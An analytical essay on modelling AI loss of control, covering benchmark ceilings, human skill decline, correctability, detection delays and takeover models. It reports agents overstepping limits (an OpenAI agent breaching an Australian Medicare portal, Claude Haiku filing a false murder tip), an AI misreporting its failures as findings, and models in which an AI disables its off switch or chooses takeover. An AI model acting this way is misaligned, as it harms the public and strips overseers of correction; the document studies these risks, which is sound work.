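Using harder tests only postpones the problem of scores reaching their ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on the hacking test ExploitBench, and describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure. The same model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. A modeller who built K from the first three tests would therefore find almost no room left for progress, even though the OSWorld score leaves plenty.

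An open-ended index avoids the ceiling. The research group Epoch AI compiles one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on it and that Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 174. But before using the index for K, a modeller would still have to work out which score corresponds to a human expert.

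### Measures of real work

Exams also differ from jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain such scores in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which reports an earlier round of the same project. The score is the share of grading requirements that a model's output meets, and 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. They warn that a task scored at 65 per cent has still failed, and that the score doesn't put AI 65 per cent of the way to automating the job, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low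 that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts finished tasks instead. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate varies widely with the kind of work. For August to mid-October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs and serves models. The rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention,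 so including them would more than double the rate for that range.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, sets an even stricter standard, with human judges comparing AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's work.

| Measure | What 100 per cent would mean | AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam average, Park and colleagues | Expert scores on all four exams | GPT-4.1 | 96% |
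| Epoch AI's tasks, Hong | Output meets every requirement for an employee | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% |
| Epoch AI's tasks, Hong | The same | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours, OpenAI | Agents finish every task without help | OpenAI's agents | 46% |
| Freelance projects, Center for AI Safety | Every project at least as good as a professional's | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

GPT-4.1, from April 2025, has the highest number in the table, although every other system in it is newer and stronger. If a modeller treated all of these numbers as values of K, the 0.85 threshold would already have been crossed on the exam scale but not on the others. OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23 per cent in March, and a straight line through the two figures reaches 85 per cent in about October 2027. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, where the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, the line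 reaches 85 per cent in about February 2028.

K and the success rate are on different scales, so the comparison shows how sensitive the date is but doesn't give a corrected date. Park and colleagues computed 0.85 for a K that their equations compare with human skill, and that value need not correspond to a success rate of 85%. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so its trend may not reflect capability alone.

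To convert the threshold properly, a modeller would need systems scored on both scales, and the two scales would have to rank them in the same order. Even two measures of real work can rank systems differently. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's tasks, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. Unless the difference is noise, no formula can convert one scale into the other.

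It may be better to measure delegation directly, because people don't always wait for AI to outperform them before they delegate. OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day in October, even though agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which gives that figure, also describes an Anthropic index in which Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index is closer to the model's D, the share of tasks people delegate, than to K, though it covers one company and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

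### Measuring human skill

The equations subtract human capability H from AI capability K, so the two need a common unit, but Park and colleagues don't always use one. In their fit to the PISA school tests, H = 1 corresponds to a score of 787, so the 2022 average of 472 gives H = 0.60. For AI, K = 1 corresponds to an expert's exam score. GPT-4, at 0.86, is far above a population at 0.60 but below professionals at 0.95, so the choice of human scale determines whether people have a reason to delegate.

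The evidence that skills decline comes mostly from single professions or classrooms. Park and colleagues use a study by Budzyn and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After 12 weeks of working with AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) unaided at a rate 21 per cent lower than before. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over those weeks, such as a different mix of patients.

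In the tutoring study, by Bastani and colleagues, students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on an exam without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such gap. The control group makes this better evidence that the AI caused the difference, but the students may have learned less without forgetting anything. Park and colleagues treat the whole difference as forgetting, although their model has separate terms for learning and forgetting.

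They convert each result into a forgetting rate using β = −ln(1 − decline)/t, which assumes that people delegate everything and learn nothing for time t. The last column below follows from their rates.

| Skill | Observation | Forgetting rate | Time to lose half the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance | 17% below controls after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | 15 sessions |
| Finding adenomas | 21% decline after 12 weeks | 0.02 per week | 35 weeks |
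| Spatial memory | Correlation of −0.68 with GPS use over 3 years | 0.01 per month | 6 years |
| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% failed basic tasks after about 20 years | 0.002 per month | 29 years |

Park and colleagues say that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but they are comparing a rate per session with a rate per month. If the sessions were weekly, the factor would be about 100. The time unit matters just as much for their simulation, whose 200 steps last under four years if a step is a week and nearly 17 years if it is a month.

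The bottom two rows also require a large assumption to get from the observation to a loss of skill. A correlation measures how consistently two things go together, so −0.68 doesn't by itself imply the 30 per cent decline that Park and colleagues assume. For the pilots, they treat a 38 per cent failure rate as a 38 per cent fall in average skill. If the pilots who failed had slipped from 1 to 0.9, just below the pass mark, and the rest had lost nothing, average skill would have fallen by under 4 per cent, and the forgetting rate would be about a twelfth of the one in the table.

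### Can one average stand for a society?

Suppose a society has only two skills, finding adenomas and piloting, and delegates both completely. At the rates in the table, skill at finding adenomas falls to half after 8 months and piloting skill after 29 years. Their average falls to half after 32 months, when doctors have 6 per cent of their skill left and pilots 94 per cent. Using the average would therefore put the exit from the safe set two years too late if the set requires half of full skill in medicine, and about 26 years too early if it requires half only in aviation.

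Skills can diverge even within one profession. Park and colleagues cite evidence that pilots kept most of their manual skill but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over. AI systems' abilities are also uneven, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* for measuring them as a profile. A modeller can do the same for people, then keep as variables only the skills that the safe set depends on. Averaging those skills is acceptable if they rise and fall together, or if a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another.

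### From a measurement to a date

The bowel examinations can illustrate how to attach a scale to a variable and get a date from it.

1. Define the unit. Let H be the doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI, divided by their rate before they started using it, and let time run in weeks. The safe set is H ≥ 0.5.
2. Name the observation. Doctors work without AI at set intervals, on a comparable mix of patients, and the hospital records what they find. The observation after 12 weeks is a decline of 21 per cent.
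3. Give the error range. Suppose, for illustration, that the true decline could be anywhere from 11 to 31 per cent. The forgetting rate is then between 0.010 and 0.031 per week.
4. Recompute the date at both ends. With full delegation, H reaches 0.5 after 35 weeks on the central estimate, 22 weeks at the fast end and 71 at the slow end. If a hospital needs ten weeks to bring back unassisted practice, the last week in which it can decide to do so is week 25, with a range from week 12 to week 61.

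The range is lopsided, so quoting the central date with an equal margin on each side would be misleading.

The same steps apply to AI capability. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a threshold is 24 months away at the historical rate, it is about 13 months away at 1.9 times that rate, with a range of about 9 to 16 months across the interval. If the threshold is also uncertain, the modeller should combine its lowest value with the fastest progress and its highest value with the slowest.

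An interval of this kind covers error within one scale. To cover uncertainty about which scale to use, the modeller has to repeat the whole calculation, including the threshold, with another defensible measure. The set of tests should also stay fixed between measurements. Hong and colleagues dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but it lowers the average even though the model is no worse. If four tasks score 65 per cent and a fifth scores 100, the average is 72, and dropping the fifth lowers it to 65.

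If the early date has passed and the late one hasn't, the measurements don't settle whether people can still act in time. A modeller should then report both dates and say which measurement would narrow the gap most.

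## Safe set one: people can still correct AI systems

Measuring AI capability and human skill doesn't settle which values of those variables are acceptable. One common answer is that a state is acceptable as long as people can still correct AI systems. This is appealing because nobody has to know in advance exactly how AI should behave, since people can fix mistakes as they find them. But "correct" has several meanings, which give different safe sets.

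### What "able to correct" can mean

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines it more narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when people have no clear path to regaining it. If people lose control of a system for a month but always have a clear way to regain it, that counts as loss of control under the code's definition but not under the report's.

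Shutting a system down can also be much easier than getting it to do what people want. If an AI system runs a city's power grid and nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand, the operators can switch the system off, but the city would go dark. The city would still pass a test based only on whether people can shut the system down.

It fails the test in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, not counting goals that would come about anyway. Chin and colleagues derive four requirements, and the grid operators could fail any of them.

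| Requirement | How the grid operators could fail it | What a model would have to track |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | The city council is deadlocked over replacing the system | Whether anyone can decide, and how fast |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Faults don't show up on the operators' screens | Time to detect, decide and repair |
| Enough capacity for whatever goes wrong | Ten faults occur at once, and the staff can handle one | Repair capacity and backlog |
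| Aligned goals among everyone involved | A contractor earns a bonus for uptime and hides faults | Whether the people doing the repairs want them done |

Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who holds it and at what level. A delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive on time while each driver controls the truck. A modeller therefore has to say who does the correcting and what they must be able to achieve. On this definition, people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example if fake AI-generated evidence overwhelms the courts.

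Corrigibility, by contrast, is a property of the AI system itself. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a system that cooperates when its developers try to change it or turn it off, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They want such a system to tolerate or assist correction, to avoid deceiving or manipulating its developers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that any new systems it builds can also be corrected.

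One scheme in the paper compensates the system for exactly what it would lose by being shut down. The system then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the off button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into its successors. None of the paper's schemes meets all four demands.

People can fail to correct a corrigible system because they don't notice its faults, and they can correct a system that resists if it is weak enough. The safe set therefore depends on the state of the people as well as the AI.

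### Human power and the off switch

A broader approach is to measure how much people can achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could reach. Let V(s, g) be the probability that someone in state s would reach goal g if they pursued it. Their power, in bits, is

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

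Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain then has 1 bit of power. Someone who can pursue any of four goals, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, has 0 bits, because 4 × 0.5² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. The measure favours reliability whenever ζ is above 1, a condition that Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

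They propose building AI systems that try to increase human power, and they expect these systems to be largely corrigible. But in their 2025 analysis, they find that such a system would generally disable a button that destroys it, unless it estimated that people were very unlikely to press the button. It might also disable its pause button if it estimated that it greatly increased human power.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a person can reliably reach 16 goals with the system's help and 4 without it, so their power is 4 bits with help and 2 bits without. A working off switch adds one more goal, having the system off, and raises the person's power from 4 to 4.09 bits. Pressing the switch reduces it by about 2 bits. A system that maximised expected bits would disable the switch if it estimated the chance of a press at more than about 4 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's objective penalises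 large losses more heavily, so its threshold would be lower.

If the safe set requires at least 3 bits of human power, a world in which the system has disabled its off switch is safe, and a world in which people have just used the switch is not. If the safe set instead requires that people can turn AI off, the first world is unsafe and the second is safe. Human power is therefore not a substitute for correctability, though it may be worth protecting for its own sake.

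### Correctability as a capture basin

The definition can now be made exact. Let B be the set of states in which AI systems behave acceptably, and let τ be the longest time a correction may take. A state is correctable if some human action returns the system to acceptable behaviour within that time:

R(τ) = { x(0) : some actions in U bring x(s) into B at a time s ≤ τ }

R(τ) is a capture basin with a deadline. If a modeller uses it as the safe set, the kernel contains the states from which people can keep the ability to correct AI systems for the whole horizon T. The model then has two time limits, τ for each correction and T for the ability to correct.

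As it stands, the definition has a hole. Every state in B counts as correctable, because it already meets the target at time zero. An AI system that behaves well today but that nobody could fix if it went wrong would therefore pass. To close the hole, the modeller lists the faults that could plausibly occur and requires that people could correct each of them:

K = { x : x is in R(τ), and so is the state after any fault on the list }

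Adding faults to the list can only shrink this safe set, and allowing more time for correction can only enlarge it.

How long is reasonable depends on how much harm people will accept along the way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three grades:

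- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

If τ is a month, the safe set might include only states that risk deviations, but if τ is ten years, it could also include states that risk a long and very damaging loss of control. Since τ limits only how long a loss of control lasts, a modeller who finds this too generous can also limit the harm by requiring the correction to reach B without leaving a set of tolerable states.

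Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, also describes a "state of vulnerability", in which no catastrophe has happened yet but one malfunction could set off a bounded or strict loss of control. Such a state fails the fault test if the malfunction is on the list and people couldn't correct its effects in time. Apollo Research thinks that safeguards could prevent the catastrophe, but that each change in the AI systems or their use creates another chance for it to happen. In a model with probabilities, a vulnerable state therefore carries a hazard and may still be in the kernel over a short horizon.

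### The timing condition

The control loop of Chin and colleagues implies that people must detect a fault, decide what to do and repair it before it becomes impossible to correct. Suppose these steps take 60, 10 and 20 days, or 90 days in all. If the fault becomes impossible to correct after 120 days, perhaps because the system has copied itself too widely by then, people have 30 days to spare.

Now let this window halve every six months as AI systems become faster and gain more access. A fault that begins after t months leaves 120 × 2^(−t/6) days for correction. This falls to 90 days when

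t = 6 × log₂(120/90) ≈ 2.5 months

The same formula shows what various improvements would buy.

| Change | Time needed for correction | Months until the margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 2.5 |
| Immediate decisions | 80 days | 3.5 |
| Detection in 30 days | 60 days | 6.0 |
| Detection in 10 days | 40 days | 9.5 |
| Window halves every 12 months instead of 6 | 90 days | 5.0 |

People can correct any new fault in time during the first two and a half months. But if the window for correcting faults keeps halving whatever they do, any fixed response time eventually becomes too long, so the kernel for an infinite horizon is empty.

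Suppose, however, that a pause in AI development would stop the window from shrinking but takes two months to come into force. People must then order it within the first two weeks or so. If they miss that deadline, they can still fix every fault that appears for another two months, but they can no longer prevent the eventual loss of their ability to correct the systems. Monitoring that cuts detection time to 10 days would move the deadline to about month 7.5, provided the monitoring is running before the original margin runs out.

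The average detection time can make the situation look safer than it is. Decision and repair take 30 days, so people must detect a fault within the first 90 days of the original 120-day window. If detection takes 60 days on average and an undetected fault has the same chance of being found each day, people detect only 78 per cent of faults in time, even before the window starts to shrink. With four independent faults, the chance of detecting all four in time is 36 per cent.

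Repair capacity also matters. Suppose one team repairs one fault at a time, each repair takes 20 days, and a new fault begins every 15 days. Each fault then waits five days longer for repair than the one before. With the window fixed at 120 days, the seventh fault's wait uses up the whole 30-day margin, and the eighth fault is repaired too late. A model that allows only one fault at a time would miss this, so the backlog may have to be a state variable.

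### How long detection took in 2026

An incident from 2026 gives some idea of real delays. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said officials learned of this almost three months later, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

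That figure combines detection with disclosure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) separates them with a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

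The delay to use in the model depends on who has to make the correction. OpenAI could change its agent as soon as it knew about the problem, but Services Australia had to close the hole in its own portal. The next table adds the example's 30 days for decision and repair and compares the total with the 120-day window.

| Corrector | Days from breach to learning of it | Days including decision and repair | Months until the margin is gone |
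|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At most 54 | At most 84 | At least 3.1 |
| Services Australia | 84 | 114 | 0.4 |
| Prime minister's office | 92 | 122 | Already gone |

The window is invented, but the delays are real, and they are enough to change the answer from three months to none.

In the other incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip on 18 July about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Its assignment was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, which was 81 days after the submission. Anthropic may have found the tip earlier, so 81 days is only an upper limit on its own detection time.

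Both delays are close to the 60 days in the example, but two cases can't establish a typical figure. These delays may be longer than the delay for a serious fault, which would probably attract attention sooner. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. But an average over known cases will tend to be too short, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. A system that hides its faults would also take longer to catch than the systems in these two cases.

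### Do roughly correctable systems get corrected further?

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that people don't need to get corrigibility exactly right. He reasons that a roughly corrigible system will help its overseers find and fix its remaining flaws, because the overseers want them fixed, and that it will therefore become more corrigible over time. He describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction around acceptable outcomes.

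A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system moves towards some end state by itself, given how everyone in it behaves. Being in a basin of attraction is a stronger condition than being in a capture basin, which requires only that some course of action would take the system to the end state. If Christiano is right, the kernel could be large, and people would not need to manage the transition perfectly to stay inside it.

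Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, disagrees. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, since a system can achieve almost no goal after people have shut it down. He adds that many arguments against accepting correction may occur to a system only when it is highly intelligent. A system could therefore help its overseers for years and stop once it became more capable. Heitzig and Potham's analysis gives this worry some separate support, since an AI system designed to empower people could still disable its own pause button.

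A toy model helps to locate the disagreement. Let e be the share of corrections that a system resists. In each round of development,

e(next) = e − r·e·(1 − e) + d

Here r is the fraction of the resistance that people would remove if the system cooperated fully, 1 − e is the degree to which it cooperates, and d is the new resistance that each more capable version adds. Let r be 0.5.

If d is zero, e shrinks towards zero from any starting point below 1, as in Christiano's picture. If d is 0.08, there is still a broad basin, but systems that start in it, below e = 0.8, settle at 0.2, where they resist a fifth of all corrections. Systems that start above 0.8 get worse until they resist every correction. If d exceeds r/4, or 0.125, new resistance always outpaces repair and there is no basin.

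The basin can also disappear because people get worse at finding flaws. If r falls to 0.25 while d stays at 0.08, a system that had settled at 0.2 slowly deteriorates, reaching 0.78 after 25 rounds and 0.82 after 26. The system recovers if people restore r to 0.5 by round 25, but not if they wait until round 26 or later.

The model assumes that people can correct every flaw if the system cooperates enough. But some flaws might lead a system to resist correction of those same flaws. If 5 per cent of the new resistance were of this kind and people could never remove it, the basin would vanish after about 55 rounds, even with r at 0.5.

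The argument depends on whether people can remove flaws faster than new capabilities add them, and on whether any flaws make a system resist their removal. Christiano's reasoning gives grounds for hope about systems whose flaws are ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't show by itself that the kernel is large, because the values of r and d for future systems are unknown.

### Unused ability and the wrong correctors

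People can keep the ability to correct AI systems but stop using it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The kernel does not capture passive loss because it counts the options people have, even if they never use them.

Suppose that a faulty system sets off a warning every 15 days. If staff investigate every warning, detection takes 15 days, correction takes 45, and the margin in the timing example lasts eight and a half months. If they investigate one warning in four at random, detection takes 60 days on average, and the margin based on that average lasts only two and a half months. The kernel reflects the longer period because investigating every warning is possible. A modeller who expects staff to go on as they are should also compute the date with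 their actual behaviour fixed. The difference of six months is the time that people could gain just by using the ability they have. (Political limits, such as voters' attitudes, still count as limits on their actions.)

The definition of the safe set also doesn't specify who should be able to correct AI systems. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was able to correct its agent about four weeks before anyone in the Australian government knew there was a problem. If only one company can correct AI systems, the state is safe in a model of that company's options and unsafe in a model of the public's. Even a state in which a small group had used AI to seize power would count as safe, as long as the group could still shut down and redirect its own systems.

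## Safe set two: no AI takeover has happened

The second safe set includes every state except takeover, in which AI systems have gained power that people cannot take back. Takeover is therefore an absorbing state, which the modelled system never leaves after entering. This safe set is simpler than one that requires people to be able to correct AI systems, because the modeller doesn't have to specify which faults they must be able to correct, how quickly, and who does the correcting.

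This safe set appeals to modellers because they need only the probability of moving from each state into a single bad one, not a scale of human control. They can also disagree to some extent about when a takeover happened without affecting the analysis. Suppose AI systems become able to overpower everyone in March and do so in September, and nobody can stop them in between. Whether a modeller dates the takeover to March or to September, the point of no return is the same, because the disputed months lie outside the kernel either way.

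### Too late before takeover

That point can come long before takeover. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, makes this argument to people who are planning careers around AI risk. A career plan that takes five years to pay off is no use if the last chance to change the outcome is four years away, even if takeover itself is ten years away. He defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and gives three examples:

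- A superhuman AI agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon release their own. There is no time to persuade them not to.
- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown, and safety research falls behind.
- AI systems that are good at little except persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

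All three worlds are in the safe set, since no takeover has happened. The kernel excludes them only if the model contains whatever makes them hopeless, such as the number of rivals, the strength of political opposition or the quality of public debate. A model that tracked only AI capability would not exclude the persuasion example, because AI isn't very capable in it.

Kokotajlo's definition also differs slightly from the edge of a kernel. It concerns how much difference people can make, while a kernel concerns how good the best achievable outcome is. Two invented worlds show how these criteria can give different results.

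| World | Chance of avoiding takeover on the default path | Chance with the best available action | In the kernel if the requirement is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | Yes |
| B | 5% | 40% | No |

In world A, people cannot influence the risk, so they are past the point of no return by Kokotajlo's definition, although they will probably be fine. In world B, people have failed the 90 per cent requirement but can still make takeover much less likely. Someone deciding whether to keep working on the problem needs to know the difference between the two chances, so a modeller should report both.

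Critics of the definition object that influence may fade gradually, with no particular day on which people lose it. Kokotajlo allows for this, and adds that the loss may have begun years ago. But if much of people's influence has already gone, it is unclear why the point of no return should still be in the future. One reply is to measure the loss from the influence people have now. The date then depends on when the measurement starts. If influence halves every five years and the point of no return comes when a tenth of the starting amount is left, measuring from 2020 puts it in 2036 and measuring from 2026 puts it in 2042. A threshold in percentage points of risk, such as the ability to reduce the chance of takeover by at least five points, doesn't depend on a starting year.

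Another objection is that a takeover happens on a particular date, whereas a point of no return depends on what actions people could take. For example, if a ball is dropped and the net can hold a ball travelling at 10 metres per second, people have about one second to catch it. If the net can hold one travelling at 20 metres per second, they have about two. The objection is fair when someone gives a date for the point of no return without listing the available actions, but in a formal model the modeller has to list them.

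### When the AI chooses

In many models, takeover happens with some probability. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) instead treats it as a decision by an AI system that cares only about its own reward. The system receives a reward r in each step while it runs, and nothing after it is shut down. As long as it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each step. It can also confront them, which always succeeds. Confrontation reduces its total reward by C once and leads to an absorbing state in which nobody can shut it down.

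The system values each step's reward at γ times the previous step's, where γ is between 0 and 1. Its gain from immediate takeover is the value of confronting people minus the value of cooperating:

Δ = [−C + γr/(1 − γ)] − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

Because nothing in the model changes over time, the system takes over at once if Δ is positive and never does if Δ is negative. With r = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperating is worth 50.25 and confronting people is worth 99 − C. The system therefore takes over if C is below 48.75, or about 49 steps' worth of reward.

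People appear in this model only as p, the chance of shutdown, so they have no controls, and the kernel contains only the states that stay safe without human intervention. If people could choose p, the formula would give the highest value at which the system still has no reason to take over.

| Cost of takeover, in steps of reward | Highest chance of shutdown per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.12% |
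| 50 | 1.05% |
| 90 | 10% |

The more likely people are to use the off switch, the more the system gains by disabling it. If p is zero, it gains nothing from takeover, even when takeover has no downside for it. People could therefore stay in the no-takeover safe set forever by promising never to shut the system down, provided it believed them, but keeping that promise would weaken their ability to correct AI systems. This conflict depends on the assumption that takeover always succeeds. If better shutdown mechanisms also made takeover more likely to fail, they could deter it.

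Saklakov also gives people a choice between trusting the system and trying to shut it down first. Mutual trust can be an equilibrium only when Δ is negative; otherwise people expect betrayal and strike first. These results describe what each side would choose, but a kernel also depends on who wins if both attack, which the game doesn't specify. The modeller has to decide who moves first and whether to rely on the AI's incentives.

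| Assumption | States in the kernel |
|---|---|
| The AI moves first and would gain from takeover | AI shut down |
| The AI moves first and would lose from takeover | AI running under human control; AI shut down |
| The AI moves first, and people must be safe whatever it does | AI shut down |
| People can always shut the AI down before it moves | AI running under human control; AI shut down |

The third row uses a robust viability kernel. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017), a study of disease control, defines this as the set of states from which a single strategy works in every scenario considered. The kernel suits a modeller who doesn't trust estimates of the AI's goals, but if takeover is always possible and always succeeds, it rules out running the AI.

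None of these kernels gives a date, because p, C and γ are constant. They would if, for example, takeover became easier as the system grew more capable. Saklakov points out that this makes the analysis harder, because the system might do better by waiting. People would see it cooperating in the meantime, and their model would need a state variable for the system's plans to distinguish this from real cooperation.

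### When takeover might be good

A safe set that excludes every takeover also excludes any that would turn out well. Growiec and Prettner (2026) take this possibility seriously in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, transformative AI, which can do all economically valuable work better than people, arrives with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. They define a takeover as AI making the most important decisions when people can no longer interfere. This includes cases where people handed over those decisions voluntarily to keep up with competitors.

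The outcome then depends on the AI's goals. With probability p₃ they conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is "non-corrigible", which in this model means that it fails to adjust its goals when circumstances change or people learn more about what they value. (People cannot correct it themselves after takeover.) Both paths end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so

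p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Comparing two of their illustrative scenarios shows why the choice of safe set matters. The last three columns follow from the probabilities.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Takeover | Doom | Good takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 80% | 15% | 65% |

The upper scenario is much safer if the safe set excludes every takeover, but the lower one is slightly safer if the set excludes only doom. Growiec and Prettner always rate a good takeover above no takeover, because they assume that slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. They put growth at 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover and consider rates of 5 to 40 per cent after one.

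Their results partly justify the no-takeover set, which might otherwise seem far too strict. With growth of 30 per cent, a discount rate of 3 per cent and their preferred degree of risk aversion, a benevolent planner would accept at most a 0.28 per cent risk of immediate extinction in exchange for the faster growth. A planner with these preferences would reject both scenarios in the table, so excluding all takeovers is a reasonable approximation until people are almost certain of the AI's goals. If the planner is less averse to risk, so that extra consumption never stops adding to utility, the acceptable risk rises to 45 per cent and the approximation fails.

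The model cannot provide a point of no return because it starts at takeover. The planner's only decision about AI, whether to develop it, comes earlier. A modeller could still use the model's outcomes to divide takeover into two absorbing states, a good one inside the safe set and a bad one outside it. The modeller would then need probabilities for the AI's goals and a judgement about which goals are good enough.

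Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk without takeover. They also argue that once transformative AI exists, competition would make it hard for people to stay in charge for long. If so, the probability that a takeover has happened keeps rising over time, and the choice of time horizon largely determines the probability of remaining in the safe set.

### A budget for risk

To include this accumulation, let h(t) be the hazard of takeover at time t. In a short interval dt, a share h(t)dt of the worlds without a takeover undergo one. If S(t) is the probability that none has happened by time t, then

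dS/dt = −h(t)S(t), with S(0) = 1

The solution is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral is the cumulative hazard. It can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies the same formula to any catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, gives the example of a hazard of 1 per cent a month. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 after a year, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. After ten years the probability is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70 per cent.

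To stay safe with probability at least β, people have to keep the cumulative hazard at or below −ln β. A constant hazard of 1 per cent a month reaches that limit quickly.

| Required chance of no takeover | Budget for cumulative hazard | Time until a hazard of 1% a month uses it up |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.010 | 1 month |
| 95% | 0.051 | 5.1 months |
| 90% | 0.105 | 10.5 months |
| 75% | 0.288 | 2.4 years |
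| 50% | 0.693 | 5.8 years |

The kernel now contains the states from which some policy keeps the cumulative hazard within budget for the whole horizon. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) defines it for discrete steps and shows how to compute it. The modeller works backwards from the end of the horizon and, instead of crossing out states, gives each safe state the highest probability of staying safe that any action offers. The kernel at confidence β contains every state whose probability is at least β.

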